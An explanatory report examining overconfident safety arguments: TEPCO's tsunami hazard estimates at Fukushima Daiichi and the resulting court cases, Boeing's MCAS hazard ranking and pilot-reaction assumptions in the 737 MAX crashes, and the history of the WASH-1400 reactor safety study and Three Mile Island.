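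In November 2010 TEPCO presented an expected tsunami height of 5.7 m at an international symposium and said it had confirmed the safety of its plants using the 2002 method. Synolakis and Kânoğlu criticise TEPCO's study for using a 20 m grid, too coarse to represent the breakwater properly, and for apparently not calculating how far the water would run up onto the site.

The regulator, NISA, knew that TEPCO had made new estimates with the society's method, but TEPCO never formally submitted them and NISA neither approved nor rejected them. According to TEPCO's timeline, it briefed NISA on the Jogan tsunami in August or September 2009 and briefed it again in March 2011. NISA was waiting for a full tsunami evaluation, which TEPCO planned to finish by 2016, and the licence still specified a tsunami height of 3.122 m.

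### The evidence from 869

In July 869 a large earthquake, now known as Jogan, sent a tsunami across the plain around Sendai, north of Fukushima. Synolakis and Kânoğlu dispute the claim that nobody had documented it before 2001. A 1974 catalogue gave the earthquake a magnitude of about 8.6 and cited nineteen earlier studies.

Scientists were less sure where the Jogan earthquake had happened, and they tried to locate it from the sand that the tsunami left inland. In 2001 Minoura and colleagues placed it off Miyagi prefecture and estimated a tsunami of only 2 to 4 m on the Fukushima coast. In 2008 Satake and colleagues, using more deposits, proposed a magnitude 8.4 earthquake that extended from off Miyagi to off Fukushima. Satake had served on the subcommittee that produced the 2002 method, which left Jogan out because so little was known about it.

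Satake sent TEPCO a draft, and the company ran a simulation with the new model of the Jogan earthquake, the best available in 2008. In the simulation, the water reached 8.7 m in front of Units 1 to 4 and 9.2 m in front of Unit 6, which was too low to flood the ground around the reactors. The result was still alarming because TEPCO had protected the seawater pumps only against about 6 m. The trial with the 1896-type earthquake was a stronger warning.

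TEPCO then looked for sand left by the Jogan tsunami. It dug five boreholes near its two Fukushima plants and found tsunami deposits in the two northern ones but not in the three southern ones. The company thought this did not quite fit Satake's model and wanted more research. TEPCO had removed most of a high cliff that once stood at the site. Synolakis and Kânoğlu repeat a Japanese seismologist's remark to the *Wall Street Journal* that the site had no trace of great tsunami damage because of this cliff.

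### What a hazard curve adds

A hazard curve shows, for every height, the yearly chance of a higher wave, which the 2002 method left out. Analysts list the earthquakes that could affect the site, estimate how often each happens, and simulate the tsunami from each. Since a simulation is never exact, they treat the calculated height as the middle of a range. The yearly frequency of a tsunami above height h is then

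frequency above h = Σ (frequency of earthquake i) × (probability that its tsunami exceeds h).

Suppose an earthquake happens once in a thousand years and its simulated tsunami is 5.7 m high. If real heights typically differ from simulated ones by a factor of 1.35 either way, the tsunami has about a 3% chance of exceeding 10 m, which gives a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. If a second earthquake is just as frequent but its simulated tsunami is 12 m high, that tsunami has about a 73% chance of exceeding 10 m. Including it raises the total frequency to about 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or 25 times the earlier figure. Leaving an earthquake out of the calculation can therefore matter far more than an error in simulating the ones included.

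When experts disagree about whether an earthquake is possible, analysts can build a logic tree by drawing a curve for each opinion and giving each a weight. *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (2006), a conference paper from TEPCO and Tokyo Electric Power Services, used a logic tree to produce an average curve, with higher and lower curves showing the uncertainty.

In this trial, TEPCO estimated the frequency of a tsunami above 10 m at Fukushima Daiichi to be between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per year. The company regarded the work as a test of a method still under development and did not treat the result as the real frequency. Even the lower value was about 25 times the core damage frequency that TEPCO reported for Unit 1 in 2010, a figure that excluded tsunamis.

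*Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method* (Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura, 2017) examines how much such a result depends on which earthquakes analysts allow for. Sugino and Iwabuchi worked for the secretariat of Japan's nuclear regulator, and Imamura had served on the 2002 subcommittee. Their paper presents two hazard curves for a point off Fukushima where the sea is 150 m deep, both calculated as if the date were 10 March 2011, the day before the earthquake.

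The old model used the magnitudes that the government's earthquake researchers had forecast before 2011. The new model divided the plate boundary into 22 segments and allowed neighbouring segments to break together, which produced 93 possible earthquakes with magnitudes from 7.9 to 9.6. It also allowed some parts of a large fault to slip two or three times as far as the average.

| Yearly probability of a higher tsunami | Height with the old model | Height with the new model |
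|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | About 2 m | About 4 m |
| 10⁻⁴ | About 3 m | About 16 m |
| 10⁻⁵ | About 5 m | About 25 m |

A reconstruction of the 2011 tsunami gave a water level of 6.9 m at this point. The yearly probability of exceeding that level was less than 10⁻⁶ on the old curve and about 10⁻³ on the new one, at least a thousand times higher. These probabilities can't be compared directly with TEPCO's result for 10 m at the plant, because a tsunami changes height as it enters shallow water.

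Sugino and colleagues attribute this difference to removing the limit on earthquake size. The old model allowed no earthquake much larger than those on record, so a wave like the one in 2011 was possible only if a simulation had a very large error. The location of the earthquakes does not explain the difference, since the old model already allowed 1896-type earthquakes anywhere along the trench.

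In TEPCO's 2008 trial calculation, moving an earthquake of known size to the trench off Fukushima was enough to flood part of the site. Producing a wave as high as the one in 2011 also required a larger earthquake.

The new curve does not prove that analysts would have arrived at 10⁻³ before the accident. Sugino and colleagues chose their model after seeing a magnitude 9 earthquake, and used its pattern of slip in their rules. But they estimated how often large earthquakes occur by extrapolating from smaller ones between 1980 and February 2011, which analysts could have done before the accident. This gave a frequency for an earthquake like that of 2011 close to the government researchers' later estimate.

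### What happened at Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, helps show how much of the error at Fukushima Daiichi was due to the method. Onagawa's operator, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, used the same 2002 method and estimated a tsunami height of 13.6 m. The 2011 tsunami reached about 13 m there according to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, and 13.8 m according to the IAEA. The method's estimate was therefore close at Onagawa but more than 7 m too low at Fukushima Daiichi.

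Part of the difference comes from the coast. Onagawa lies on a V-shaped inlet, which makes tsunamis higher, while the shore at Fukushima Daiichi is nearly straight. But when TEPCO assumed a large earthquake nearby in a 2008 trial calculation, it got a height of 15.7 m even on that straight shore. At Onagawa, the historical record included large earthquakes off Sanriku, so Tohoku's engineers had to account for them. The method worked well there because such earthquakes had happened recently enough for people to record them.

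But the calculation came too late to decide where to build Onagawa. In 1968 a committee of civil engineers at Tohoku interviewed local people and concluded that the largest likely tsunami was about 3 m, almost the same as TEPCO's figure. They also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, though they did not know how high the water had risen locally. They set the ground at 14.8 m, a very different decision from TEPCO's.

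Onagawa is good evidence that judgement can make up for a poor record, but the plant had little room to spare. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, to 13.8 m, and damaged four of the plant's five outside power lines. Seawater entered a basement through a conduit for the pumps. Building at 14.8 m was wise, but a somewhat higher wave could have made that height look inadequate. TEPCO's managers also used judgement when they set the 2008 trial aside, so judgement alone does not guarantee caution.

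The operator of the Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima, improved on the estimate from the civil engineers' standard method, which had predicted a tsunami height of 4.9 m. In 2007 Ibaraki prefecture published a different earthquake scenario for its disaster planning. The operator then recalculated, obtained 5.7 m, and raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 m. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that workers had finished a new side wall on 9 March, two days before the earthquake. Two of the plant's three emergency generators survived and kept the reactor cool.

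### Could TEPCO have known?

Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that anyone experienced in tsunami engineering should have seen the problem. They write that good practice is to assume the largest earthquake inferred from the record can happen anywhere along the coast in question. They trace this idea to the Japanese seismologist Ando, whose study of another Japanese trench had been cited 369 times by the end of 2010. They find it inconceivable that plants so close together had different design earthquakes.

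They also point out that engineers apply safety factors to earthquake shaking, and ask why TEPCO had no similar margin for tsunamis, which are harder to predict. They think emergency generators placed 6 m above the base of the plant would probably have survived, and that putting them there would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The National Academies committee, however, thought that raising the generators, batteries and switching equipment might not have been enough.

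The main objection to this argument is that it relies on hindsight. In 2007 the Central Disaster Management Council, a government body that plans for natural disasters, considered the proposal to plan for a large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima. It rejected the proposal because it was unclear whether planners could assume an earthquake where none had happened before. The prefectures also left it out of their plans, and every nuclear utility used the civil engineers' method. TEPCO could therefore say that it had followed the accepted standard while the experts continued to disagree.

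The reply is strong against the claim that TEPCO should have predicted the magnitude 9 earthquake, but much weaker against the claim that it should have protected the plant from flooding. The council was choosing earthquakes for general disaster planning. A reactor has to withstand much rarer events, so it needs a different threshold for taking a possibility seriously. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers now warns that suitable tsunami measures depend on their purpose. In its *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016), the society also accepts that its historical information was insufficient and recommends using probabilistic methods alongside the older approach.

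A rough calculation shows that even low confidence in the 2002 assessment would have justified action. The trench produced three great tsunamis in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. It is roughly 800 km long from Sanriku to Boso, and the earthquake in TEPCO's trial calculation ruptured 200 km. If such earthquakes are equally likely everywhere along the trench, one should strike any given 200 km stretch about once in 530 years.

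Three events are too few for a precise rate, and an analyst could reasonably have doubted that all parts of the trench behave alike. But even if the analyst gave the assessment only a 5% chance of being right and otherwise assumed no risk, the expected frequency would still be about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, almost equal to the usual limit of 10⁻⁴ for core damage from all causes. To dismiss the 2008 result safely, TEPCO needed good evidence that such an earthquake was very unlikely off Fukushima, and a few centuries without one were not enough. By that measure, the tsunami argument was overconfident before the accident.

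### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have considered whether individuals should have foreseen the tsunami. In the only criminal trial over the accident, the prosecution accused three former TEPCO executives of negligence that led to the deaths of 44 elderly patients during or after evacuation. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's decision, the charge concerned a tsunami higher than the 10 m-high ground around the reactors.

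On 5 March 2025 the court upheld the acquittals of two of the executives, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. According to Newsday, it held that the 2002 long-term assessment was not considered reliable enough and that the executives could not have predicted a tsunami of that size from it. The case against the third, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had ended when he died in October 2024.

Shareholders at first won a civil suit against former executives. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found the 2002 assessment scientifically credible and ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award on 6 June 2025 and dismissed the shareholders' claims. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the court found the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects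 damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the judges did not regard the long-term predictions as "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures.

In a separate compensation case in January 2024, the Tokyo High Court had held that the state could not have foreseen flooding above the site from an earthquake of Jogan's size (summarized in Japan's Ministry of Justice, 2024). This fits TEPCO's simulation of that earthquake, in which the water stayed below the reactor buildings. On the 2002 assessment, the judges based their decision on causation rather than foreseeability. They could not conclude that regulatory action would have prevented the accident.

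Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, called the 2025 civil ruling "logically flawed". According to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*, he said it meant that nobody could ever be liable for neglecting safety, because people still cannot predict earthquakes and tsunamis. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

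The judges asked whether the warnings were firm enough to oblige particular executives to act, so their rulings do not show that TEPCO's safety argument was sound. A reactor operator has to show that a damaging flood is very unlikely, and a credible warning weakens that case even while scientists still dispute it.

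## How the hazard assessment of MCAS depended on the pilots

Boeing's engineers considered the failure that later led to two crashes, whereas TEPCO's analysts left tsunamis out of their risk assessment. The engineers knew that MCAS might push the nose down when it should not, but they expected pilots to correct this at once, so they rated the failure as fairly mild.

### Why the 737 MAX had MCAS

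In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing decided to update the 737 instead of designing a new airliner. The update needed larger engines, but the previous model's engines already hung only 17 inches (43 cm) above the ground, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines further forward and higher up.

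The MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The engines tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already high. Pilots noticed the effect in the wind-up turn, a certification test flown at high speed and a high angle of attack. The FAA requires the force on the control column to change smoothly during this manoeuvre, but they felt the resistance decrease as they pulled back.

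Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem. It then added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust the stabiliser's angle, or "trim" the aircraft, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser moves far enough, it can overpower the elevators.

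*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes MCAS as Boeing first delivered it. The system activated when pilots were flying manually, the wing flaps were fully retracted, and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. It then moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, and moved it back once the angle had fallen. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

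Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on either side of the nose. MCAS used only one sensor on each flight, alternating between the two, so a false high reading from that sensor was enough to activate it.

### How the severity rank allowed a single sensor

The functional hazard assessment for MCAS had to cover both the system failing to activate when it was needed and the system activating when it was not. Engineers rank each failure by severity. The rank determines how rare the failure must be, and how much analysis and backup equipment the manufacturer needs to show that it is that rare. The rank also guides the procedures and training that pilots receive.

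Boeing identified two hazards from unintended MCAS activation in normal flight and rated both as major. In one of them, MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could, as happened in the accidents. Boeing used "major" for a failure that would be rare and might make the aircraft harder to control, remove a backup or give the crew more work.

The FAA's current limits for each rank are only a point of comparison here, because Boeing worked to the 1988 edition of the guidance. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 hours. If MCAS required two sensors to agree, and they failed independently, both would have to read falsely high in the same hour to trigger it wrongly.

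| Severity rank | Permitted rate per flight hour | One sensor (10⁻⁵) | Two sensors that must agree (10⁻¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | About 10⁻⁵ | Just meets the limit | Meets it |
| Hazardous | About 10⁻⁷ | 100 times too frequent | Meets it |
| Catastrophic | About 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 times too frequent | Meets it |

If Boeing had ranked the failure catastrophic, the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures would have required a second sensor or some other independent check, however reliable the first one was. Boeing would also have had to examine causes that could affect both sensors, such as ice or a faulty repair procedure. If only 1% of false readings had a shared cause, the rate of false readings from both sensors at once would rise from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures.

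Cross-checking two sensors would have added little risk. The simplest response when they disagree is to switch MCAS off, and Boeing did not consider losing MCAS very serious. An internal email from May 2014, which the House committee obtained, rated a failure of MCAS as minor if the pilots were warned about it and major if they were not.

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which is based on the Boeing 767. That version takes data from at least two sensors and moves the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots can deactivate it by pulling back on the column.

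False readings were foreseeable, since the sensors sit outside the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Without the number of hours flown, this count does not give a failure rate. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. It was vulnerable, but this was acceptable under the rank Boeing had chosen.

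### What Boeing expected pilots to do

Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions about pilots when assessing flight controls on all its models. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure or exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve any extra force on the column, usually by re-trimming, and would follow any emergency procedure they had memorised for the failure.

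The NTSB does not say how many seconds "immediately" meant. The House committee puts it at four, based on FAA guidance about how quickly pilots recognise and deal with a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the trim motor keeps running by itself. Under the procedure for that fault, the crew holds the column firmly, switches off the autopilot and automatic throttle, and disconnects the trim motor with two cutout switches. They then trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

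Boeing expected pilots to recognise unintended MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, but the two look different. Boeing had reasoned about a stabiliser that moved continuously, whereas MCAS moved it for up to about ten seconds, paused, and started again after the pilots had trimmed. The 737 also has a speed trim system that moves the stabiliser automatically during ordinary manual flight. Indonesia's accident investigators, whom the committee quotes, thought that a crew who did not know about MCAS might mistake its movements for speed trim. Few crews knew about MCAS, because Boeing had removed it from the flight manual with the FAA's permission.

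The reasoning was also partly circular. Engineers use the severity rank to decide what procedures and training pilots need, but Boeing chose the rank by assuming that pilots would already respond correctly. Because the rank was mild, Boeing then had little reason to check whether pilots needed more help.

Boeing tested its assumptions in an engineering flight simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser at the same speed and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to unintended activation "regardless of underlying cause", so it did not simulate the faults that might cause it.

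As a result, the test left out most of what a crew would experience after a sensor failure. The aircraft uses angle of attack for other purposes too, so a falsely high reading triggers a false stall warning from the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column. It also distorts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which triggers two more warnings. An airline crew would therefore have several problems to recognise at once, rather than the one that Boeing's pilots had.

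In June 2016, some Boeing staff discussed what would happen if a false reading set off MCAS. According to the meeting notes, they expected other systems such as the stick shaker to react as well, considered MCAS "small in comparison", and saw no need for a redesign. They treated the additional warnings as a reason to worry less about MCAS and did not test whether pilots could still identify the problem.

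### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

One simulator result should have cast doubt on the four-second assumption. According to the House committee, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues on 1 November 2012 about two pilots who had experienced a runaway stabiliser during a wind-up turn. The first recognised and stopped it in about four seconds with help from the other crew member. The second pilot took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the condition "catastrophic" because the aircraft was going too fast to recover.

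The engineer asked whether trained pilots would react quickly enough to justify a rating of "hazardous", or whether Boeing should choose "catastrophic" because some would not. Boeing chose "hazardous" for wind-up turns. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

The result is limited evidence about the accidents because it came from a demanding manoeuvre that airline pilots do not normally fly, and Boeing's "major" rank applied to normal flight. One slow response is also little evidence of how often pilots are slow. But the test showed that the same failure could be hazardous or catastrophic depending on a few seconds of reaction time. If a professional test pilot in a simulator could take more than ten seconds, Boeing needed good evidence that airline pilots dealing with several warnings would take only four.

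### A stronger system with the same rank

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and allowed it to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. MCAS also needed a high g-force to activate, so the aircraft had to be manoeuvring hard. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

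The NTSB's description of MCAS as delivered does not mention a g-force condition. If Boeing had kept one, a false angle-of-attack reading during an ordinary climb would not have been enough to activate MCAS. Without it, the system depended on the angle-of-attack sensor to detect when the aircraft was near a stall.

The larger limit also made the pilots' reaction time more important. In the accidents, a full movement lasted nine or ten seconds. If the stabiliser moves 2.5 degrees in ten seconds at a steady speed, a pilot who reacts after four seconds has to correct one degree, and a pilot who reacts after ten has to correct all 2.5. At the same speed, the original version would have reached its 0.6-degree limit in 2.4 seconds, so both pilots would have had to correct the same amount.

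The NTSB reports that after this change, pilots evaluated the new version in a motion simulator and Boeing kept the same hazard rank. Like the earlier tests, these did not examine the combined effect of the warnings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), from a panel that included nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessment and safety analysis as MCAS changed. It also criticised Boeing for not adequately reviewing or validating its assumptions.

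Repeated activation was a further problem because MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount each time, whatever its starting position. If the pilots fully reversed the first movement, the second was no worse than the first. But if MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots reverse only 1.5, the aircraft is 3 degrees out of trim after three rounds, which is further than a single activation could have taken it.

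Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one. That judgment was reasonable only if crews fully restored trim after each activation. In June 2016, after a test pilot had found MCAS working against attempts to trim, one engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but added that a pilot might fight the system and gradually end up badly out of trim. According to the House committee, Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

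### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, the same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker operated throughout the flight. After MCAS had activated several times, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain cut off the electric trim with the cutout switches, then restored it, and the problem returned almost at once. He cut it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

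The next day, on Lion Air flight 610, the stick shaker started as the nose lifted for take-off. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's speed and altitude. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up, and MCAS activated again about five seconds later. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended. After they retracted them, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

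Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker and several warnings followed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

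This was the response Boeing had expected, but it came too late. At least 17 seconds passed between the start of the first activation and the start of the second. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the cutout switches had disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed two brief electric trim movements, which suggests that the pilots had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

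| | Boeing's simulator tests | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between sensors | Not simulated | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Stick shaker | Not simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airspeed and altitude warnings | Not simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of cutout switches | Expected promptly | After several activations | None reported by the NTSB | After the second activation |
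| Outcome | Rank of major | Safe landing | Crash | Crash |

The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely did not use the cutout switches when MCAS first activated.

### Whether crews and maintenance explain the crashes

Other failures contributed to both accidents. Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesia's final investigation blamed the Lion Air crash on design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. In its review of the MAX, the FAA (2020) cites the investigators' finding that a replacement sensor on the aircraft had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The investigators could not establish whether mechanics had tested the sensor properly after installing it.

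Investigators disagreed more sharply over the Ethiopian crash. According to Flightradar24, Ethiopia's final report in December 2022 named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, and the American and French accident investigators took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* quotes the NTSB's position that MCAS was part of the cause, but that appropriate crew action also mattered. The NTSB believed that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. Airways reports that it gave particular weight to the pilots' failure to reduce thrust, which let the aircraft go too fast.

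Good evidence supports this view. The Lion Air crew of 28 October had shown that pilots could control the aircraft after the same fault. After the first crash, and before the Ethiopian flight, regulators had also told airlines how to deal with unwanted stabiliser movement. However, Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators had required written instructions but no formal training. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that Ethiopia's report was "deeply flawed" and hid failings by the crew and the airline, though he accepted Boeing's responsibility. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died in the crash, feared that such criticism would obscure the main cause.

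But these points bear more on who caused the accidents than on whether Boeing's assessment was sound. Safety analysts have to allow for crews of ordinary ability, for badly repaired sensors, and for sensors damaged by birds, which is what the American and French investigators think happened in Ethiopia. Ranking the hazard as major was justified only if almost every crew would save the aircraft, so it is not enough that a good crew could have done so.

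The more often the sensor fails, the larger the share of crews that must keep control of the aircraft. At the illustrative rate of one false reading per 100,000 hours, keeping crashes to one per billion hours would require that no more than one crew in 10,000 lose control. Crews lost control on two of the three flights that the NTSB examined. Other crews may have handled the same fault without anyone recording it, but even with a hundred such crews, the failure rate would be about 2%, which is 200 times too high. As with the venting of the reactors at Fukushima, analysts had judged human performance under much easier conditions than those of the accidents.

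### What the FAA's guidance permitted

In its guide to flight testing, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that pilots would take "immediate action" to reduce unusual control forces after a failure. The NTSB considered Boeing's assumptions consistent with this guidance and the related rules. However, the guidance did not clearly explain how manufacturers should allow for several simultaneous warnings. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how such warnings could affect pilots' responses, but its recommendations covered the FAA as well as Boeing's assessment.

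FAA rules let Boeing assume that pilots would respond correctly, but with conditions. Manufacturers had to design systems and warnings to minimise crew errors, and to consider in their analysis what warnings the crew would receive. Boeing therefore still had to examine what might prevent a correct response.

There was also evidence at the time that the assumption was weak. In 1996, an FAA team warned that the many alerts after a major failure could make it hard for pilots to find the original fault. In 2002, a joint FAA-industry study found no method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. French investigators reported in 2012 that a series of failure messages had not helped the crew of Air France flight 447 diagnose blocked airspeed sensors before their Airbus crashed in 2009. The House committee records that the Joint Authorities Technical Review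 looked for research behind the FAA's figures on pilot reaction times and found none.

Boeing's hazard ranking was therefore overconfident by the standards of its own time. The company had a record of a slow pilot response in its own simulator and published warnings about multiple alerts, and it could have tested a false sensor reading with its existing equipment. But the method it used allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly. The NTSB was concerned that other aircraft might have the same weakness, and recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to re-examine every other American-certified airliner for which they had made similar assumptions.

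## How well calculated accident rates have matched experience

People study Fukushima Daiichi and the 737 MAX because their safety arguments failed, so these two cases cannot show how often accepted arguments fail. Counting accidents can also understate how often these arguments are overconfident, because many plants with overconfident safety arguments never have an accident. If an operator calculates a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year and the true value is 10⁻³, the reactor still has a 96% chance of running for forty years without core damage.

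A fairer test compares the calculated accident rate with the actual rate across many reactors. The first large study to calculate such a rate was American, and the regulator praised it, partly disowned it and later built on it.

### The rise and partial fall of WASH-1400

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. It had no way to calculate how likely such an accident was. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the commission polled experts, arrived at a probability of roughly one in a million per reactor-year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

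Attempts to produce better estimates in the 1960s gave enormously different results. One contractor could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation, while another estimate ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ per year. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, but experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

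In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a new study. Some of its leaders hoped that low probabilities would "bury" the alarming 1957 report. Before he had done much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The commission's leaders then approved the full project in May 1973.

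In a draft of August 1974, Rasmussen's team used detailed analysis to estimate the overall accident probability at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, about sixty times the familiar figure of one in a million. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human errors and common-cause failures, and little from the large pipe breaks that had dominated safety work. The method's sponsors did not expect these results, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

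The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over regulation, published the final report, WASH-1400, in October 1975. Its press release said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that a nearby resident's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in five billion. The executive summary listed the reactor figures alongside the risks of air crashes and other accidents, whose rates came from long records.

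Critics in Congress thought this gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the calculated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bands, the ranges meant to contain the true values, were too narrow.

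The reviewers blamed sparse data, faulty statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. Some errors made the calculated risk too high. For example, the analysts gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise, which had helped save the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama during a fire in 1975. The reviewers also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

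Defenders of WASH-1400 conceded part of the criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely twelve times too high, but it also found the error bars too small by a factor of thirteen.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless judged fault trees and event trees a sound method and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissented because he doubted that analysts could apply it well enough to be highly confident that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

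On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. In the same statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. Staff could no longer use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision, but they could still use them to compare designs.

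The same statement also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, which was easy to overlook. *WASH-1400*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history of the study (Bartel, 2016), quotes the *New York Times* headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". Replying to a correspondent who had misgivings about the methods, the NRC insisted that it had not withdrawn support.

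### What Three Mile Island did and did not confirm

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped while the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The operators shut down pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted.

Three Mile Island was a small loss-of-coolant accident, a type that Rasmussen's team had ranked among the important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect that finding. But Rasmussen's team had not predicted the exact sequence of events. Bartel explains that it had analysed a pressurised-water reactor with different steam generators, and had not considered that operators might turn off the pumps because they misread an instrument.

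The accident is weaker evidence about the calculated probability. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years, so at the calculated rate of one accident in 17,000 reactor-years, the chance of having had one was about 2.3%. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the event consistent with the study's probability for a release of that kind. An event that unlikely gives some reason to suspect that the estimate was too low, though it could have happened by chance. If the estimate had instead been twelve times too high, as Science Applications thought most likely, the chance would have been only 0.2%.

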